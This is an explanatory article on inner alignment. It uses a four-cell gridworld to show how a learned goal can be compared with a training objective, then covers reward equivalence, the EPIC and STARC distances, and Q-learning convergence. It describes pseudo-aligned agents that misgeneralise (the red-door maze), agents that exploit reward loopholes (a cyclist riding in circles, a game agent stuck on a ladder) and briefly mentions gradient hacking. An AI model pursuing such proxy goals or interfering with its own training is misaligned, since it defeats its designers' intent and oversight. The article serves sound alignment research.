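# When a learned goal can be proved to match its training objective

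## What would it mean for a learned goal to match a training objective?

In machine learning, an engineer writes down a score, and a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts a system to raise it. The resulting system scores well, but if it makes choices, such as moves in a game or turns in a maze, it may make them by a criterion that nobody wrote down. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the ends their designers intend, worry that this criterion could differ from the score. Checking this requires comparing the two, and in general nobody has defined that comparison exactly. It does have an exact definition in a handful of restricted settings, where researchers can sometimes prove that the two match, or that they need not. Most of these settings come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for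 what it does.

### Reinforcement learning in four cells

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state after each action, a reward for each step, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount rate reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t.

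The running example is a small MDP. Four cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from the left. An agent in cell 2 or cell 3 can step left or right, and the episode ends when it enters cell 1 or cell 4. A coin lies in cell 4. Entering the coin's cell gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and γ is 0.9.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is the sum of its discounted rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. Reinforcement learning usually scores a policy by its expected return. Suppose episodes start in cell 2 or cell 3 with equal chance. Only four policies involve no randomness, and their expected returns are easy to work out.

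| Move in cell 2 | Move in cell 3 | Return from cell 2 | Return from cell 3 | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| left | right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| right | left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| left | left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy in the third row shuttles between the two middle cells forever and never collects anything.

Expected return grades a whole policy. To grade a single action one needs the Q-function, which gives the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. The values depend on that policy. If the agent will flip a fair coin for every later move, stepping right from cell 2 is worth about 0.56. If it will play as well as possible, the same step is worth 0.9. The optimal Q-function, written Q*, assumes the best possible play afterwards, and it satisfies

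Q*(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ],

where r is the immediate reward and s′ the next state. In cell 3, stepping right earns the coin at once, so its value is 1. In cell 2, stepping right earns nothing now and leads to a position worth 1, which makes 0.9. Stepping left from cell 3 leads to cell 2, where the best continuation is worth 0.9, so the detour is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Stepping left from cell 2 ends the episode with nothing. An agent that takes the action with the highest Q* in each cell goes right both times, which is the best policy in the table.

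### Three objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the terms used for this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because the search for a shape that keeps water in the bottle was done by its designer. A learning algorithm is an optimizer, because it searches through settings of a network's parameters. The trained network could also be an optimizer if training produced a network that plans. In that case, they call the learning algorithm the base optimizer and the trained network the mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they say means the opposite of "meta".

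The *training objective*, which Hubinger and colleagues call the "base objective", is the quantity the learning algorithm uses to select between systems. In reinforcement learning it is generally the expected return. The *learned goal* is the criterion the trained agent uses to select between its own possible outputs. Hubinger and colleagues call this the "mesa-objective", but only in agents that run an internal search. The broader term is useful because an agent that looks up the larger of two numbers in a table hardly searches but plainly chooses by a criterion. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, though they concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

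Their *behavioural objective* is the goal an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, and they define the behavioural objective as the reward function that perfect IRL would recover. Everything has a behavioural objective in this sense, including bricks. For a bottle cap, it may be only "1 if the actions taken are those that are in fact taken", which is true but uninformative.

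Even that empty objective takes some care to write as a reward for each step. Suppose we describe the agent that always goes right in the four cells with a reward of 1 for every step right and 0 for every step left. Always going right is then not the best policy, because from cell 3 the agent would collect a total of about 4.74 by shuttling back and forth forever, but only 1 by finishing at once. A reward of −1 for every step left and 0 for every step right does make "always right" optimal, and it doesn't depend on the coin.

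The learned goal and the behavioural objective can also differ in a competent planner. Suppose an agent uses an internal map to search for routes to the coin, and it is placed somewhere the map is wrong. Its learned goal is still the coin, but its movements may look like the pursuit of something else, or of nothing.

Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned with the difference between the training objective and the learned goal. They call removing this difference the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is the separate task of choosing a training objective that captures what the programmers want. A mesa-optimizer is "robustly aligned" if its objective agrees with the training objective across distributions of situations, and "pseudo-aligned" if the two agree on past training data but not across the situations that may follow. For example, suppose an agent learns to navigate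 mazes in which every door is red. The training objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door, which in those mazes coincides with a different objective that gives a reward of 1 for reaching something red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to a door or to a red object, with equal skill in either case.

### The type objection

These definitions depend on the word "agree". In *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Spencer Becker-Kahn (2022) asked what that word could mean. Let S be the set of systems that the learning algorithm searches through. The training objective is a function f that assigns a number to each system in S. Suppose that one of these systems, m, produces its output on a task by searching a set Σ for elements that score high on a function g. The learned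 goal is g. The function f is therefore defined on S and g on Σ, and the set-up doesn't require these to be the same set.

The four-cell example shows the difficulty. There, the training objective f scores policies, and it gives 0.95 to "right, right". Suppose the trained agent works by picking a destination. It internally scores cell 4 at 7 and cell 1 at 3, then walks towards the cell with the higher score. We can't say whether 0.95 agrees with 7, because f scores only policies and the agent scores only destinations.

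Becker-Kahn concluded that the word "gap" is misleading because it suggests two comparable things with some distance between them, whereas the two objectives are in general incomparable. On this view, robust alignment is at best a strange extreme case in which S and Σ, or f and g, somehow coincide, and at worst impossible. He also objected to the later definitions in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020), which require the policy that would be optimal for a learned goal to be "impact aligned" with the training objective. He pointed out that the text explains impact alignment only as a relation between an agent and humans, in which the agent does nothing humans would judge to be bad, and so leaves alignment with a training objective undefined.

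One commenter under the post thought the trouble went deeper, because a reward function does not have the type of an objective. This is partly right. A reward function assigns values to single steps, while f assigns them to policies, and training uses the rewards as signals for changing the agent's parameters. Slides from 2026 by de Font Reaulx describe the same tension in the study of natural agents, where reward faces two opposing demands, that it supply update signals and that it be what the agent tries to achieve. In an MDP, though, an explicit formula turns a reward function into a function on policies, using the transition probabilities, the discount rate and the distribution of starting states to calculate each policy's expected return. If the learned goal can also be written as a reward function, the same formula turns it into a function on policies, and the mismatch of types disappears.

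### Building a common domain

Several commenters tried to supply the missing comparison. One imagined two robots, one that wants to turn the world into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. The two are obviously misaligned with each other, but by Becker-Kahn's reasoning nobody could say so, because each robot's preferences guide a search over its own actions. One can express the conflict by giving each robot a utility function over states of the world. The commenter added that these utility functions belong to an abstract model of the robots and not to their machinery, which is not a problem as long as the model holds.

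Another commenter worked out a construction in detail. Write X for the set of task instances and O for the set of outputs. Since the agent does produce outputs, there must be some map φ from the internal objects in Σ to outputs in O, so that on instance x the agent outputs φ(σ) for the σ that scores highest on its criterion g_x. Each output then inherits a score: u_m(x)(o) is the highest value of g_x among all internal objects that φ sends to o, or minus infinity if there are none. On the training side, assume that f is an average over task instances of some utility u* for the output on each instance:

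f(m) = expected value, over x, of u*(x)(m(x)).

Now u_m and u* are both functions of an instance and an output, and one can measure the distance between them.

For the destination-picking agent, cell 4 maps to "right" and cell 1 to "left", so in both middle cells "right" gets cell 4's score of 7 and "left" gets cell 1's score of 3.

The training side is harder. We can treat each cell as a task instance and each move as an output. If f were an average of separate utilities for the move in cell 2 and the move in cell 3, the scores of "right, right" and "left, left" would have the same total as those of "left, right" and "right, left", because both pairs use each of the four moves exactly once. In the table, the totals are 0.95 and 0.5, so no such u* exists for single moves, whatever weights the two cells have. A step right from cell 2 has value only if the agent will also step right from cell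 3, and an average over separate moves cannot represent that dependence.

There are two ways around this. The first is to treat the whole path from the starting cell as the output, so its utility is its return. The second is to grade each move by Q*, which assumes optimal play afterwards. The Q* grades do not reproduce f. Averaged over the two cells, they give the shuttling policy 0.855, when its true score is 0. But they do identify the same best policy as f, which is enough for many purposes.

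A different commenter proposed keeping the agent's search procedure, replacing its goal g with another goal g′, and checking whether the altered agent would score higher on the training objective f. If it would, g was not fully aligned with f. In the example, an agent that heads for cell 1 scores 0, while the same agent scores 0.95 if its destination is cell 4. This test requires no translation, but as the commenter acknowledged, it assumes that the agent contains a search procedure that can be separated cleanly from its goal. That assumption holds for a hand-written program, but it is a substantial claim about the internals of a trained network.

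The training objective and the learned goal can also both be defined as functions that assign a number to each setting of the network's parameters. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, an analysis of how a network might interfere with its own training, takes this approach, possibly with the condition that each function gives the same number to networks that behave identically on all inputs. The two functions then have the same domain, but this leaves open how to find the learned goal's function for a given network.

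The bluntest reply came from a commenter who described a table of Q-values for an MDP with three states, updated by temporal-difference learning until the values settle. This rule moves each entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for what follows. The commenter asked in what sense this system had not learnt its training objective. The reply succeeds for this case because each entry is the value of an action in a state, in the same units as the reward, and the agent chooses actions by comparing these values.

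The type objection shows that "agreement" has no meaning until someone specifies a translation, but it does not rule one out. Becker-Kahn wrote that his argument shows only that one cannot keep both his formalization and the original framework unchanged. He could imagine restricting attention to an explicit class of training objectives and defining how to compare learned goals with them.

### Four requirements for a proof

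A proof that a learned goal matches a training objective needs a common domain for the two, a rule for when they count as the same, a way to recover the learned goal, and coverage of enough situations.

The common domain is usually either the set of transitions, on which reward functions are defined, or the set of state–action pairs, on which Q-functions are defined. The shuttling policy shows that this choice matters. Two objectives can have the same best policy and still rank the worse ones differently.

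Once both objectives are on the same domain, requiring them to be numerically equal is too strict. Doubling the value of the coin doubles every Q-value but changes no choice. Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition for some function Φ on states, also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Whether the destination-picking agent's goal matches depends on the rule. The agent scores "right" higher by 4 in both cells, whereas Q* is higher for "right" by 0.9 in cell 2 and by 0.19 in cell 3. The goal matches if the rule requires only the same best move in every cell, but not if the rule also compares how much better one move is than the other, even if it ignores differences in overall scale. A rule can also be too lax. If a goal matches whenever it makes the agent's policy optimal, then a reward of zero everywhere matches every policy.

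Recovering the learned goal is easy when the agent is a table. Because the transitions here are deterministic, the equation for Q* can be rearranged to give the reward for a step, which is Q*(s, a) minus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. Stepping right from cell 2 gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, stepping left from cell 3 gives 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, and stepping right from cell 3 gives 1, because the episode ends there. This recovers the coin reward exactly, because the table's entries have a known meaning and the observer knows the transitions and the discount rate. With a neural network, the observer has only behaviour or unlabelled parameters to work from.

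The agent in the red-door mazes lacked coverage. In the four cells, "go to the coin" and "go to cell 4" prescribe the same moves as long as the coin stays in cell 4, so no amount of further training there will distinguish between them. If the agent can see where the coin is and the coin is moved to cell 1, the two goals prescribe opposite moves in both middle cells. An agent that heads for the coin still scores 0.95, while one that heads for cell 4 gets there as efficiently as before but scores 0. Alignment researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. To rule it out, a proof must either cover the situations in which the candidate goals differ or assume something that ties the agent's choices there to its choices in training.

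## When do two reward functions express the same goal?

When the training objective and the learned goal are both written as reward functions, a test of whether they match has to ignore changes that don't affect the goal, so the first step is to identify those changes. Requiring the two functions to be numerically equal is too strict, since doubling the value of the coin changes no choice. Requiring them to be numerically close doesn't work either. Coin values of 0.001 and −0.001 give almost the same reward function, but an agent maximizing the first walks to the coin and an agent maximizing the second avoids it.

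### Scaling and shaping

The simplest way to change a reward function without changing the goal it expresses is positive scaling, or multiplying the reward by a positive number. This multiplies every policy's expected return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Potential shaping is a less obvious way to change a reward function without changing the goal it expresses. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) calls Φ a potential function. The added term rewards the agent for moving to a state with higher potential and penalizes it for moving to one with lower potential. In the four-cell example, let Φ be 0.5 in cell 3 and zero elsewhere.

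| Step | Coin reward | Shaped reward | Q* with coin reward | Q* with shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 → 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 → 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 3 → 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Three of the four rewards are different, but stepping right still beats stepping left by 0.9 in cell 2 and by 0.19 in cell 3.

This holds for any potential, because the added terms cancel. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … shaping adds

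(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. With finitely many states Φ is bounded, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows. Shaping therefore changes the return of every path from s₀ by exactly −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. In the example, every policy's expected return falls by 0.25, the average potential of the starting cell, so the ranking of policies stays the same, even among the bad ones.

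The penalty for moving back is essential. If a designer rewards the step from cell 2 to cell 3 with 0.45 and gives no penalty for the return, an agent starting in cell 2 collects about 2.37 by moving back and forth forever, but only 1.35 by fetching the coin. Klassen (2016) quotes a case from 1998 in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

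Terminal states must have zero potential, for a similar reason. With Φ(1) = 2, the step into cell 1 would earn an extra 1.8, and no later step would cancel it because the episode ends there. This also explains why, in the earlier attempts to describe an agent that always goes right, rewards of 0 for right and −1 for left made "always right" optimal, but rewards of 1 and 0 did not. The two pairs differ by the same constant on every step. In a process that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, because it is equivalent to shaping with the constant potential c/(γ − 1). In the four cells, the bonus stops when the episode ends, so the agent gains by delaying the end.

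Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward other than potential shaping can make the wrong policies optimal in some environment. Someone who knows the states, actions and discount rate but not the transition probabilities can safely change the reward only by scaling or potential shaping.

### What known transitions allow

Someone who knows the transition probabilities can change the reward function in more ways without changing the goal. Suppose the floor of cell 3 is slippery, so that a step right reaches the coin with probability 0.8 and slides the agent back to cell 2 with probability 0.2. With the usual reward of 1 for reaching the coin, the step has an expected immediate reward of 0.8. If the reward is instead 0 for reaching the coin and 4 for sliding back, the expected immediate reward is 0.2 × 4, which is also 0.8. Expected returns depend only on this average,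 so every policy scores the same under both reward functions, even though they appear to express different goals.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) named this change S′-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. It covers any change to a reward function that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state. Rewards for impossible transitions, such as a jump from cell 2 straight to cell 4, can take any value. On the original dry floor, where each step has only one outcome, these are the only rewards that S′-redistribution can change.

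In a fixed environment where every state is reachable, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. This is a theorem of Skalse and Abate, and *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) relies on it.

Preserving only the best policies leaves still more room. R₂ is an optimality-preserving transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ on states such that

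expected value of [ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R₁. Here Ψ is the value of each state under R₂ with the best possible play, so the condition requires the R₁-optimal actions, and no others, to achieve that value. The reward of −1 for each step left and 0 for each step right satisfies it with Ψ equal to zero everywhere. Steps right give 0, and steps left fall short by 1. By this standard, dislike of going left is the same goal as wanting the coin.

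| Move in cell 2 | Move in cell 3 | Coin reward | Shaped coin reward | −1 per step left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0 |
| left | right | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| left | left | 0 | −0.25 | −1.45 |
| right | left | 0 | −0.25 | −5.00 |

The same behavior scores highest in all three columns, so a perfect planner would act identically under any of the three reward functions. The last column differs from the others at the bottom, where shuttling scores far worse than going straight to cell 1, so an agent that stops learning early or makes mistakes might act differently under that reward function.

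### Sameness depends on the use

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues put all these standards into one framework. In it, f is any computation on a reward function, such as finding its optimal Q-function or its set of optimal policies. Two reward functions belong in the same group if f gives the same result for both. The division of all reward functions into these groups is the invariance partition of f. If the transformations in a set T connect the members of each group and never lead out of it, then f determines the reward up to T.

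If f produces the data from which someone infers a reward, each group in the partition contains rewards that even unlimited data could not distinguish. If f is instead what someone wants to compute from the inferred reward, the rewards within a group would serve equally well. The data are good enough for the use when the data's partition refines the use's partition, meaning that every group in the first fits inside a single group in the second. Partitions ordered by refinement form a lattice, so any two have a coarsest common refinement and a finest common coarsening.

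In a fixed environment, part of this lattice is a chain that runs from fine to coarse. It starts with the reward function, followed by the Q-function, which is unchanged by S′-redistribution. Next is the Boltzmann-rational policy, which takes better actions more often and is also unchanged by shaping. The ranking of policies is also unchanged by changes in scale, and the set of optimal policies is the coarsest. Anything computed from one of these objects is unchanged by the same transformations, so no processing of a Q-table can distinguish reward functions that differ only by S′-redistribution.

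For other pairs, each kind of data rules out reward functions that the other cannot. S′-redistribution changes the returns of whole episodes but not Q-values, and some shaping changes Q-values but not those returns. Combining the two kinds of data therefore leaves less ambiguity about the reward function than either alone.

The lattice also shows that a human judge who compares stretches of behaviour without ever erring reveals less about the reward function than one who errs in a regular way. Perfect comparisons reveal only the order of the options. If the judge errs more often when two options are close in value, by a known formula, the error rate also reveals how far apart they are. An agent needs those distances when outcomes depend on chance. For example, knowing that an outcome lies between the worst and the best doesn't settle whether to prefer it to an even gamble on the two. The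 noisy judge's advantage depends on unlimited data and on errors that follow the assumed formula exactly, which real people's errors may not.

The right standard for a learned goal therefore depends on what the agent will do next. Differences that preserve the optimal policies are harmless if the agent will plan perfectly in the training environment, but if its planning may fall short, the full ranking of policies matters. A change of environment calls for a stricter standard still. Once the slippery floor is dry, the reward function that gave 4 for sliding back gives nothing for reaching the coin. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a general version of this. An S′-redistribution that is harmless in one environment can set the expected rewards in another to any values, for every state and action where the two environments' transition probabilities differ. The result requires rewards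 that may depend on the next state; if rewards depend only on the state and action, S′-redistribution can't change them.

### Measuring a near match with EPIC

Each standard so far gives only a yes or a no, and a learned goal will seldom match exactly. The usual way to check a learned reward is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, pointed out that this takes a lot of computation and can fail to detect a wrong reward. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A, as the user wants. The error shows only when A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C instead of B.

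They proposed a direct distance between reward functions, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC. It is a pseudometric, a distance that can be zero between two things that are not identical. EPIC first replaces each reward function with a canonical version,

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + expected value of [ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn independently from fixed distributions. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term and raises the third by the same amount, and the potential of s′ cancels in a similar way between the first term and the second. The last term removes constant shifts. Then EPIC calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen spread of transitions, the coverage distribution, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It runs from 0 to 1 and is unaffected by scale.

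In a small gridworld, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0 between a sparse reward and a shaped, rescaled copy that looked quite different. Two other rewards, at a distance of 0.27 from each other, led to the same best path when moves never failed but to different paths when the agent could slip off a cliff.

EPIC also limits regret, the return lost by following the policy that is best under the wrong reward. If R_A is the true reward and R_B the other, the regret is at most

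16K · ‖R_A‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖ measures the size of the true reward, and K is large if the coverage distribution neglects transitions that the two optimal policies use. The bound is loose. With uniform coverage of the four cells, K can be as high as 4 × 4 × 2 = 32, and the factor in front of ‖R_A‖ · D is then 5,120.

Poor coverage can make the distance between reward functions rank them in the wrong order. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze task, identical to the true reward except for a higher value at a spot that agents seldom visit. With coverage from random exploration, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017, smaller than the 0.036 and 0.069 of two learned rewards. Agents trained on those two rewards scored about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward, while agents trained on Mirage scored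 −30.4. Coverage that mixed random and expert behaviour revealed the problem by raising Mirage's distance to 0.397.

Drawing states independently also produces many transitions that could never happen. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), EPIC therefore evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate.

### Two-sided bounds from STARC

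Skalse, Motwani and colleagues wanted a distance that is small exactly when the possible regret is small. Their family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison or STARC, takes the transition probabilities into account and removes S′-redistribution along with shaping. One way to do this is to fix any policy, work out the value V(s) of each state under it, and replace the reward for action a in state s with

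expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) ].

If the policy in the four cells is fixed as "always right", the coin reward becomes 0 for each step right, −0.9 for the step left from cell 2 and −0.19 for the step left from cell 3. These are the earlier value gaps with a minus sign. The shaped coin reward gives the same four numbers. The reward of −1 per step left gives 0 for each step right and −1 for each step left.

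The next step is to divide each list of numbers by its length, which removes scale. The last step is to measure the distance between the results. With ordinary Euclidean length, the coin reward and its shaped version are at distance 0. The coin reward and the dislike of left are about 0.57 apart, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart.

Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under R₁, and d for the STARC distance between R₁ and R₂. Suppose an agent switches from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that scores at least as well under R₂. Then

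J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d

for some constant U. This covers every such switch, where EPIC's original bound covered only the two optimal policies. There is also a bound from below: some switch of this kind costs at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d, for another positive constant L. A nonzero distance therefore always means that some apparent improvement does damage.

A reward of −1 per step left has the same best policy as the coin reward, but a change that raises the return under one can lower it under the other. An agent that goes right from cell 2, and left or right with equal probability from cell 3, scores about −0.80 under the step-left penalty. Switching to left in cell 2 and right in cell 3 raises that score to −0.50 but lowers the return under the coin reward from 0.80 to 0.50, a drop of nearly a third of the range between the best and worst policies.

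Any other pseudometric with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors, so in this sense none is better. But the constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 may be harmless in one MDP and serious in another.

EPIC satisfies neither of these bounds. Its own regret bound scales with the size of the reward, which can be enormous even when all policies earn nearly the same return. But Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC for cases where the eventual environment is unknown, and they noted that no distance of that kind can bound regret from below. If an environment moves the agent to a random state regardless of its action, every policy is equally good and regret is always zero. STARC instead uses the transition probabilities of the new environment, which works if someone can sample from it beforehand.

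In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random MDPs, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. Estimates in larger environments are much less accurate. On a simulated robot arm, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself. The true distance was 0, but the sampled estimate was about 0.9. The estimates still put several rewards in the right order, but they were not accurate enough to certify a match.

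### Small errors with large costs

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) constructed a three-state MDP in which a nearly correct reward leads to the worst possible behaviour. In the "common state" the reward is 0, and the action "move" reaches the "instrumental goal" with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. From there the agent can stay or move to the "terminal goal", which has a large reward M and leads back to the common state. The score is the long-run average reward per step.

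The best policy always moves and earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. With ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000, a round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step. Suppose a proxy reward is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives M/20 = 50 instead of −1. Under the proxy, staying there earns 50 per step and the round trip earns about 10.3. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

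When both lists of rewards are scaled to unit length, the proxy is only about 0.05 from the true reward. The STARC distance between them is much larger because the proxy reverses the choice at the instrumental goal. As the discount rate approaches 1, the Euclidean version used above gives a distance of about 1.76 out of a possible 2.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem concerns proxies that mix true reward with value, meaning the reward that can be collected later from a state. If a fraction β of the mixture is value and the rest is true reward, the worst outcome follows whenever ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². At ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000, a mixture with 10% value meets both conditions. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and at the same ε and M, about 1.1% value is enough.

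This doesn't contradict the shaping theorem, even though value is a natural choice of potential. Shaping rewards a rise in value and penalizes a fall, so the agent gains nothing extra by going around a loop. The proxy rewards the level of value at every step, so the agent can keep collecting reward by standing still.

People's choices can introduce the mixture by accident. A common way to learn a reward is to ask people which of two short stretches of behaviour they prefer, and to assume that they judge each stretch only by the sum of its rewards. Suppose they also consider how promising each stretch's final state is. If every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward is exactly the value function plus a constant. When ε is 0.01, maximising this learned reward in the three-state example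 leads to the worst outcome for any M even slightly above 1.

The theorem about slight mixing covers only this one MDP, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to be messier than a clean blend of reward and value. They think the danger arises when high-reward states are hard to revisit and low-reward, high-value states are easy to revisit. Their example is an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. The agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key to finish the level, but it stayed at the top rung indefinitely.

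## When does tabular reinforcement learning produce a policy that maximises its reward?

The distances in the last section compare two reward functions that someone has already written down. To prove something about learning, we must also predict what an algorithm will produce. Researchers can do this for tabular reinforcement learning, in which the agent stores a separate number for each action in each state. The four cells have four numbers, and changing one doesn't change the other three, which makes training simple enough to analyse.

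### Q-learning

Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989, keeps a table of estimated Q-values that can start anywhere. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it changes one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ].

The quantity in square brackets is the target, and the step size α sets how far the entry moves towards it. The agent does not need a model of the environment.

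Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that this table converges to the optimal Q-function, Q*, with probability 1. Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, a discount rate below 1 and a separate table entry for each state and action. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes α₁, α₂, … for each entry must satisfy

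α₁ + α₂ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + … < ∞.

Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … meet both conditions. Once the table equals Q*, taking the action with the highest entry in each state is an optimal policy.

The usual proof today starts from the Bellman operator, which replaces every entry at once with the expected value of its target. If two tables differ by at most d in any entry, their best values in any state also differ by at most d. The operator multiplies those best values by γ and adds the same rewards to both tables, so the new tables differ by at most γd. This makes the operator a contraction, so only one table stays unchanged under it, and that table is Q*. In the four-cell example, the operator reaches Q* in three sweeps from a table of zeros.

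| Step | Start | One sweep | Two sweeps | Three sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 → 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 → 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 3 → 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest error | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |

Q-learning cannot apply this operator directly because it has no access to the transition probabilities. Instead, it updates each entry towards a randomly sampled target whose expected value is the operator's output. Visiting every state-action pair infinitely often provides enough samples for each entry, and shrinking the step size over time averages out the noise.

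Watkins and Dayan used a different argument, based on an imaginary card game. Each card records one step of experience, and the cards are stacked in order above a bottom card that holds the table's starting values. A player who chooses action a in state s searches down from the top for a card with that state and action. With probability α, the step size the agent used for that experience, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards beneath it. Otherwise the player looks for the next match. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the starting value for the current state and action, and the game ends. After n steps of learning, the Q-table holds exactly the optimal values of this game with n cards. As the stack grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real environment, so its optimal values approach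 Q*.

### What breaks without each condition

Suppose the table starts at zero and the agent always takes the action with the highest entry, going left when there is a tie. It walks into cell 1 every time, receives nothing and never changes an entry. If it instead moves at random one time in ten, it eventually finds the coin. One visit to each entry is not enough when outcomes are random. On the slippery floor, a step right from cell 3 slides back to cell 2 one time in five, so an agent that slides on its first try and never tries again learns nothing about the coin. Watkins and Dayan noted that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with fewer visits under such conditions.

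The theorem doesn't restrict how the agent explores, as long as the visits continue. Q-learning is "off-policy": its target uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next. On-policy methods learn from the actions the agent actually takes, so proofs for them must specify the exploration in more detail, as Singh et al. explain. An on-policy learner that keeps choosing every move by a fair coin flip would value the step right from cell 2 at 0.56 instead of 0.9.

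Learning can fail if the step sizes stay constant or shrink too fast. With constant step sizes, the noise never averages out. On the slippery floor, once the other entries are correct, the target for stepping right from cell 3 is 1 after a success and about 0.77 after a slide. The correct value is their average weighted by probability, about 0.955. With α fixed at 0.5, each success moves the entry halfway to 1 and each slide moves it halfway to 0.77, so it never settles. If the step sizes shrink too fast, the starting values continue to affect the entries however long the agent trains. With steps of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the chance that a player of the card game reaches the bottom card always stays above one half. On the dry floor, the entry for stepping onto the coin would start at 0 and never rise above about 0.42. If the entry for stepping left from cell 3 started at 0.9, it would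 stay above 0.5, and an agent following this table would move back and forth between the middle cells forever.

Without discounting, the Bellman operator need not be a contraction. If γ is 1 in the four-cell example, a table can hold the value 5 for stepping right from cell 2 and for stepping left from cell 3 and still satisfy the Bellman equation, because each value equals the best value in the cell the step leads to. Yet no policy can collect more than 1. Watkins and Dayan sketched an extension to γ = 1 for environments where the agent is bound to reach a final state whatever it does. The four-cell example doesn't meet this condition, because the agent can move back and forth between cells forever.

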